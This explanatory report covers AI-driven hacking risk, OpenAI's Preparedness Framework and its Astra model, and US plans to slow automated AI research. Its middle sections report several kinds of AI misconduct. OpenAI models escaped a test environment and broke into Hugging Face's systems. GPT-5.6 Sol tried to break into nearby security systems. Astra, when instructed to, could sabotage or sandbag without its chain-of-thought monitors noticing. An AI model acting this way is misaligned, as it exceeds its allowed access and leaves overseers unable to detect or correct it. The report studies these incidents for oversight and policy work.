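Five Eyes intelligence agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI would transform hacking within months. The AI companies' open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, followed on 27 August. It asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses with the urgency of a major incident. It also asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. The companies evidently thought that many such operators still lacked this access more than four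 months after Glasswing began.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. Like many exercise reports, the letter listed sensible tasks but gave them no owners or budgets. The letter also came late. Attackers had already used what appeared to be AI-written code against American water systems, and the NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, which began five days after the letter.

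The public learned of that rise slowly. On 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in the flaws software companies were finding, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may be based on different measures. Even so, an organisation that waited for official confirmation would have lost more than two months.

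*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to freely available hacking tools, which the attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of those tools were designed for testing defences. Attackers reportedly used a similar tool in an attack on the European Commission in October.

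Holding Mythos Preview back probably delayed misuse of that model, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. It does little to explain the five months between April and September, because the autumn attackers didn't need a model that strong. Anthropic could restrict only its own product, so its control was limited, as the cabinet's was in RAND's European exercise after the open-weight release. The attacks also don't show whether Glasswing worked, because they exploited other, familiar weaknesses.

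### What ordinary security could prevent

According to the NCSC, the autumn attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools worked faster and more cheaply and searched more thoroughly, but they were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

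It can judge only the attacks it sees, and it is less likely to see quiet ones. It has also been giving the same advice for years, so it has some reason to read new events as confirmation. But Anthropic, which developed the model, reached much the same view. In May it recommended installing updates sooner, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping detailed logs of network activity, though it admitted that this advice was "not new".

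This strongly supports no-regret measures. A hospital manager who thought AI forecasts were nonsense in 2024 could still have introduced all of these protections to guard against ordinary criminals. The protections would have helped in autumn 2026 even if nobody had predicted Mythos Preview.

But organisations had known about most of these measures for years without adopting them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment in resilience. A "no-regret" measure, one worth its cost in every scenario, still needs money and staff. It can lose out to a new scanner or roof repairs because its benefit is an attack that never happens. The signatories of the August letter also acknowledged that operators can't update some systems without interrupting essential services.

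The standard of good practice is also rising. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, calls on organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, and that the NCSC wanted organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a Moody's finding that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting.

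Going from three months to a few hours would require staff on call at night, a quick way to test each update and a way to undo a bad one. That is expensive, and a hurried update can shut down a hospital's systems, so a smaller organisation might reasonably regret the change if the threat stayed at its present level. Taking an unnecessary system off the internet is cheaper, protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet, and works while a repair is still waiting for a volunteer to get to it. That makes it a good place for a small organisation to start.

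## OpenAI's Astra: a danger threshold written in advance, August 2026

Anthropic decided to hold back Claude Mythos Preview only after seeing what the model could do. Four months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about its model Astra, but it already had a written rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, describes abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company must do when a model gains them. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the framework's highest level.

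### How the framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force when the company tested Astra. It covers only severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks an ability if it can measure that ability and there is a plausible route from it to harm on that scale. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability.

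| Ability | High level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
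| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect it with strong security during development. If the model reaches that level in biology or hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

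A model can reach the Critical level for hacking in either of two ways. It might find previously unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and write working attacks that use them, without human help. Or, given only a broad goal such as getting into a bank's payment system, it might devise a new method of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. If the result is unclear, staff can ask experts to investigate. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. Because people must meet and judge the evidence after a high score,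 the process is less rigid than the automatic trip wires that Sarma and colleagues distrust. It is close to what the European officials in RAND's exercise wanted, except that OpenAI wrote the threshold and applies it to itself.

### Four weeks from suspicion to release

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but when its test results came in, OpenAI was already tightening security because of the incident.

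| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models getting out of a test environment |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the testing continues |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident |
| After the incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| Night of 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
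| 7 August | It announces this and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It gives an account of the two-week pause. Its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It judges that Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

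OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the morning after the company reached it. OpenAI limited Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's parameters, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

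The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models meant for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed, and OpenAI might have paused this training even without a framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face incident, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. The threshold's clearest effects were the extra monitoring of Astra from 7 August and the suspension of Astra work that failed the new security rules.

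OpenAI also did not stop all work on Astra, as the words "halt further development" might suggest. Some training and tests continued under the stricter rules. OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, which it began to do on the same day. But that wording is weak, because a company can specify a safeguard in an afternoon and then need months to build it.

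Even a weak duty to pause was unusual by then. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

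OpenAI's framework contains a narrower version of the same argument. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### The duty existed, but the safeguards did not

In August, OpenAI's staff did not first have to argue about what counts as a dangerous hacking ability or whether to respond to one. They also had a precedent from June 2025, when OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described how it was strengthening safeguards and consulting experts. A month later it released ChatGPT Agent, which reached that level (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI followed much the same sequence with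 Astra.

The precedent helped less with Critical abilities, because the High level in biology had mainly required safeguards for release. With Astra, OpenAI had to make its own research safe, and the framework had no detailed plan for that. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities.

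OpenAI knew about this gap. In the framework, it said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. By December 2025 it had a strong reason to hurry. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the scores of OpenAI's models in hacking competitions had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026 it began treating a model as High in hacking. Six months later it could not rule out Critical and still had not updated the framework.

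OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new systems the company had to build instead. OpenAI isolated programs that run model-written code and separated risky research from the internet, so that a break-in at one point would not expose everything else. Staff reviewed suspended research one workload at a time to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some Astra work was still suspended on 18 August because engineers had not finished moving it to the new systems.

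OpenAI also had to monitor much more. It had concentrated on the research it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The new system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the proportion varies a lot between tasks. A company in a race has an obvious reason to put off that much monitoring until it has to.

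OpenAI also introduced a 30-minute rule. The monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In the response-time calculation from section 1, this allows about an hour for the alert and the decision. Staff who are unsure should therefore pause the activity, whereas in June, testing had continued after an alert.

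Such a rule needs an accurate monitor. Suppose the system checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in every thousand. If each of those 100 false alarms takes the full half hour, they require 50 hours of work a day, and even two people on duty around the clock would fall behind. They would have to pause a lot of harmless research or start dismissing alarms too quickly. OpenAI therefore checks in stages. Detectors that use little compute examine everything a model produces, AI systems that use more compute investigate what looks suspicious, and staff get urgent alerts only about likely serious violations.

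OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That would have been early enough, but earlier warnings had not stopped the testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe a company report that lists those warnings. People had found the problem but not fixed it, as with the buses in New Orleans.

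A short exercise can expose this sort of failure. A facilitator could send the people on duty a fake alert on a Saturday night and see whether anyone stops the test. In 2025, however, OpenAI had given "safety drills" a lower priority in the framework because it preferred to attack and assess its safeguards continuously. Such attacks can show whether a barrier holds or a detector works, but not whether anyone will act on an alert, unless they include the people who receive it.

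Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had acknowledged on 18 August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework.

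### Test results and conditions for release

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Those flaws were public, and Astra might have learned some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model at the High level, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system, it broke out of the browser and gained full control of the operating system.

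OpenAI released the model two days after announcing that it was Critical. The framework allows this if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, OpenAI added checks that can stop a task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorised, and warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

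| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking requests that use tricks to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

In the first result, about one in twelve of these requests still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI relies on other systems to catch them. The second is encouraging, but a model that passes a test 100 times without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, even if the test resembles real use. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. On 9 September OpenAI updated its main safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

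A change in Astra's written reasoning made the new safeguards less dependable. OpenAI's monitors read this reasoning, called the chain of thought, which a model produces while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without detection. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, but the monitors might be less likely to detect a violation if one occurred.

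### Who applied the threshold

OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. At each step it had a commercial interest in releasing the model. That interest doesn't always favour playing down a danger, since a "Critical" rating also advertises how powerful a model is. Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest, and OpenAI brought in METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. But under the framework, OpenAI decides when a new model warrants outside testing.

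How OpenAI now organises this work is also unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

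Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. This need not weaken the formal procedure, which depends on the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI identified the danger in Astra about a week after the reported change. The greater risk is that specialists working separately will miss a danger that spans their subjects, such as a model that is good at both hacking and AI research.

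### Where a threshold can mislead

On 7 August, OpenAI found only that it could not rule out a Critical ability. That is a sensible standard for taking precautions, because it is easier for tests to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If OpenAI had waited until it was confident, it would have lost 25 days of stricter security. But the standard has no clear limit, so a cautious company could apply it to almost any strong model, while a less cautious one could keep testing until it felt reassured.

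The definition also leaves room for judgement. It requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems, and the successes OpenAI described on 1 September involved browser software and one operating system. OpenAI reasonably took these as signs of a general ability, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have argued that two kinds of system are not "many".

A threshold for ability is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. In OpenAI's break-in test, GPT-5.6 Sol was the less capable model but far more likely to misbehave. It was also one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, along with a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explained that the incident happened during a test of the models' full hacking ability, for which it had switched off the safeguards it uses for released products. Neither model had a Critical rating,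 so the framework's strictest rules for development did not apply to them.

Laws can have the same gap. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion to the framework explaining how its practices fit Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. But according to The Next Web, Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the prototype, because OpenAI used it only internally. A threshold that applies before each risky test as well as each release would catch more of these cases.

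Any such threshold still relies on the model showing what it can do. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. Nothing suggests that Astra did so when OpenAI was measuring its hacking ability, and a model that scores 100% is not hiding much. The problem is greater when a model appears to fall just short of a threshold. The framework's remedy is to test such a model better or assume that its real ability is higher than its score.

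The threshold for AI research could be the hardest to apply in time. OpenAI rated Astra below the High level in this area, and three days after the release it announced that it had created an "automated research intern". Both statements may be true, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer and the announcement may have been about a different system. But the threshold is evidently open to interpretation.

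One sign of the Critical level in AI research is that OpenAI makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If staff waited three months to be sure, they would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The framework also has an earlier warning sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. To use this sign, OpenAI would need a test that could identify such an agent before it had done much of the research.

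## Government plans and the option to slow AI research

OpenAI set its own threshold for automated AI research and would itself judge whether a model had crossed it. The US government has published no equivalent, although researchers have urged the government since at least 2024 to plan for automated AI research.

### Proposals for emergency planning

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues asked how the US government would detect and respond to three threats: AI that escapes human control, a foreign group that steals a powerful model, and users who get a public model to help with biological weapons. In their first scenario, a company's previous model made its AI research two to three times as fast, and its new model makes it ten times as fast. Tests suggest the new model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's systems. Some employees are alarmed but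 don't know whom in government to call.

In reality, a break-out came much earlier. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, and four months later Lifland and colleagues estimated the AI speed-up at Anthropic to be only about 1.7 times. A government that waited for a tenfold speed-up before preparing for escapes would have been late.

Wasil and colleagues' main proposal was an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also wanted a plan for each scenario with triggers for activating it, regular drills, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and government inspectors inside AI companies, like those at nuclear plants.

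In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which was addressed to an administration wary of regulation. The paper argued that a badly handled disaster could set American AI back for decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, lead on AI risks. It also recommended contingency plans, regular tabletop exercises with companies, and a plan for compulsory testing if voluntary arrangements failed.

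A month later, researchers from RAND, CFG and elsewhere asked the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" on prosperity, social change and international security (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*). They wanted a lead author with high political standing and a small expert team to finish it within six months. Even if work had begun that day, European leaders would have received the report in June 2026 and would then have had to act on it.

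### What the US government has done

Most of the American progress came after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws (CGTN, 2026). The same order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading companies about the framework in early August. An AI task force under the director of national intelligence now deals with the companies, although CNAS had wanted the White House science office and the National Security Council to lead such a group.

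The work that needs money or legislation is less advanced. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, was still asking Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and asking the White House to decide which agency does what. It also wanted CAISI to place staff inside AI companies, much as Wasil and colleagues had suggested two years earlier. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers had been pending since May 2025.

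The clearest gap is the lack of scenario plans. IFP found that the government and the companies had not agreed on guidelines for a sudden acceleration caused by automated research. Classified plans may exist, but companies and hospitals can't rehearse plans they have never seen. The secrecy around Exercise Cygnus caused the same problem.

### Why automated research could cause a jump

AI research includes writing code, running experiments and choosing which experiments to try. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of this work and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs

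1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast as before. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating half of the work only doubles the speed of research. Automating 90% makes research 9 times as fast, 99% makes it 50 times as fast, and full automation makes it 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the very end. By this formula, Lifland and colleagues' 1.7 times would require AI to do only about 42% of the work.

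The formula also shows that work AI can't speed up could prevent a jump. If experiments take up 30% of research time and AI can't shorten them, research can become at most about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3), however capable the AI is.

Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, but discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, AI ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research.

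| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the top row, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a limit such as a shortage of chips. In the middle row, full automation only keeps progress on its present course. Much of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" is over which row is closest to the truth, and nobody has measured this well enough to know.

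### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

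Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi of earlier sections) stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no company thinks it can slow down alone. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in August, but that is much easier than holding back for a year while rivals continue. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went beyond the letter and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models.

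IFP examined three claims behind the letter.

IFP found some support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and METR used a simple model to forecast that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. But in August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in general AI ability. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

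Automation would pose serious risks. IFP called this plausible but hard to measure. Dangerous abilities might arrive faster than defences, companies might lose control of their models, and a company that kept its best models to itself might gain too much power.

The option to slow AI research is a good response. IFP thought its value depended entirely on how governments used it, because a slowdown could also delay new medicines and economic growth.

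### Epoch AI's test of automated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested the first claim more directly. Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. If the human method raised a test score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company would have to check such work carefully before building on it.

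This is good evidence that those models could not have replaced AI researchers, and it is in tension with Anthropic's 97%. But each result covers only one research problem, and an AI may do far better on one problem than on another. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Any such test is useful only for a short time, because models trained after researchers publish the answer may have learned it. A government that wanted a threshold based on original research would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

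The test is also weak evidence about partial automation. AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code, even if people still have all the best ideas. Both of Epoch AI's main results are therefore compatible with the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. The results suggest that full automation is further off and that governments have more time to prepare, but they are no reason to delay work that takes years.

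### What a slowdown would require

IFP thinks "pacing" could mean almost anything, so it proposes a definition. Officials and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold could continue much of its work, but would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI.

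IFP leaves CAISI to write the thresholds. One of IFP's examples is an AI that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. A great deal of private data would already be at risk by then, so an effective threshold would have to come earlier. The guidelines would also have to specify how a company could move its computing power without going bankrupt.

The US government could probably enforce a slowdown at home by threatening legal action, but foreign competitors would continue. IFP put the American lead over China at about eight months. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would last 16 months. It might last longer, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones and would have less to copy. IFP proposes extending the lead with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

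The United States now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). A larger lead over China gives the United States more time to work on safety, but the controls may also make China less willing to join an agreement.

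For an agreement to last, each country would have to be able to check that the other was keeping it. IFP describes several methods:

- Power meters could distinguish training from ordinary use, because the chips in a large training run tend to draw power in synchronised peaks. A cheat could disguise this, at some cost.
- Inspectors could rerun a random sample of a data centre's work, much as tax officials audit a few returns.
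- A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase what it had seen.

If inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs, they have a 99% chance of catching someone who runs 500 forbidden ones (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), but only an 18% chance of catching someone who needs to run only 20. They would also miss every job in a data centre they didn't know about, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to track where other countries keep their chips.

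None of these methods is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to build test equipment and a pilot data centre, and to offer prizes for detecting cheating in mock agreements. Without such tools, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres.

### How quickly the law can act

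The US government has already used one fast legal route, an export-control directive, to restrict an AI model. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 from public use under the directive by 26 June 2026, 17 days after releasing it. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks, and that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities.

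| Route | How long it took | Can the government compel a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control directive | At most 17 days from Fable 5's release to its withdrawal | Yes |
| Framework for reviewing new models | About two months from the June order to the August framework | Officially no |
| White House accord | 93 days from signing to the deadline for hiring auditors, and 124 days to the deadline for minimum standards | No |
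| FRONTIER Act, the main federal AI safety bill | Introduced in July and still before Congress in October | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October | Yes, if Congress passes it and a court agrees in each case |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Super Intelligence" safety accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December.

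*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company should have a team that monitors model safety, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to slow its research.

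Anthropic's draft bill would let the government suspend an AI model, but would make that power hard to use. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to show a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in harm, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

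Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department's judgement. It would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it alone. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, though the draft also has some useful provisions on automated research and escapes.

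American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so, but gathering the evidence would probably take longer than the hearing. If a company's research suddenly became ten times as fast, officials might have good reason to worry without being able to name a specific attack it could lead to. They would also need their own experts to make the case, so a court-based system would depend on funding for CAISI, which Congress has been slow to provide.

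Anthropic has promised to revise part of its draft bill. Its head of federal affairs said that ideas about pacing were too new to include (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, which Congress would still have to turn into a bill.

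The export-control directive quickly stopped the release of a model, but a slowdown would have to reach research inside companies, where outsiders see much less. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models, and to send the government regular confidential assessments of the risks from internal use.

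### Misuse and false alarms

A government that can stop a model within 17 days can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review framework has become a licensing system that Congress never authorised, run in secret by a president with a record of retaliation. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the rules.

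Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved because the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes two opposite rulings. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law.

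Leaving the decision to the companies is no safer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, whatever Amodei's motives.

Congress could reduce both dangers by letting the Commerce Department suspend a model under published criteria for, say, 14 days, and requiring a court's approval to extend the order. The government could then act before it had complete evidence, but it could not on its own keep a company off the market for a year to help the president's friends.

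Officials may also use an emergency power in good faith but too early. Suppose that a dangerous acceleration has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and that a warning threshold is crossed in 90% of real cases but also in 20% of ordinary years (the figures are invented). Over 1,000 years, there would be 45 real alarms and 190 false ones. If every alarm stopped research for six months, about four out of five stoppages would be mistakes, and companies would soon lobby to abolish the threshold. If an alarm only required officials to inspect the company within a week, false alarms would do little harm.

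### What to build first

The table sorts the main measures by whether they would be useful even if AI progress were slow, and by whether officials could improvise them in a crisis.

| Measure | Useful if progress is slow? | Could officials improvise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI models | Yes | No. Hiring and training take too long |
| Repairs to vulnerable software | Yes | No. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them |
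| Early warning of new diseases | Yes | No |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | Partly. Companies can volunteer reports, but legal protection needs legislation |
| Suspending one company's public model | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Yes. The government did so in June 2026 |
| Thresholds for automated research | Mostly no | Partly. Officials can write a number in a day, but not test it or get companies to agree |
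| A plan for moving computing power to safety work | No | Partly |
| Tools for verifying an international slowdown | Mostly no, though they could help check other AI agreements | No |
| An agreement with China to slow research | No | No, unless both sides already have a draft and a way to check compliance |

The first four are no-regret measures. IFP's plan for disease surveillance, for example, would cost $80 million a year and add genetic sequencing to existing tests of travellers, patients and wastewater.

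Verification tools are easier to neglect because they matter mostly if AI advances quickly, and by then it would be too late to start developing them. IFP estimates that a good cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. A government could fund one without deciding whether it will ever want to slow AI research, and could wait for much stronger evidence before actually slowing it.
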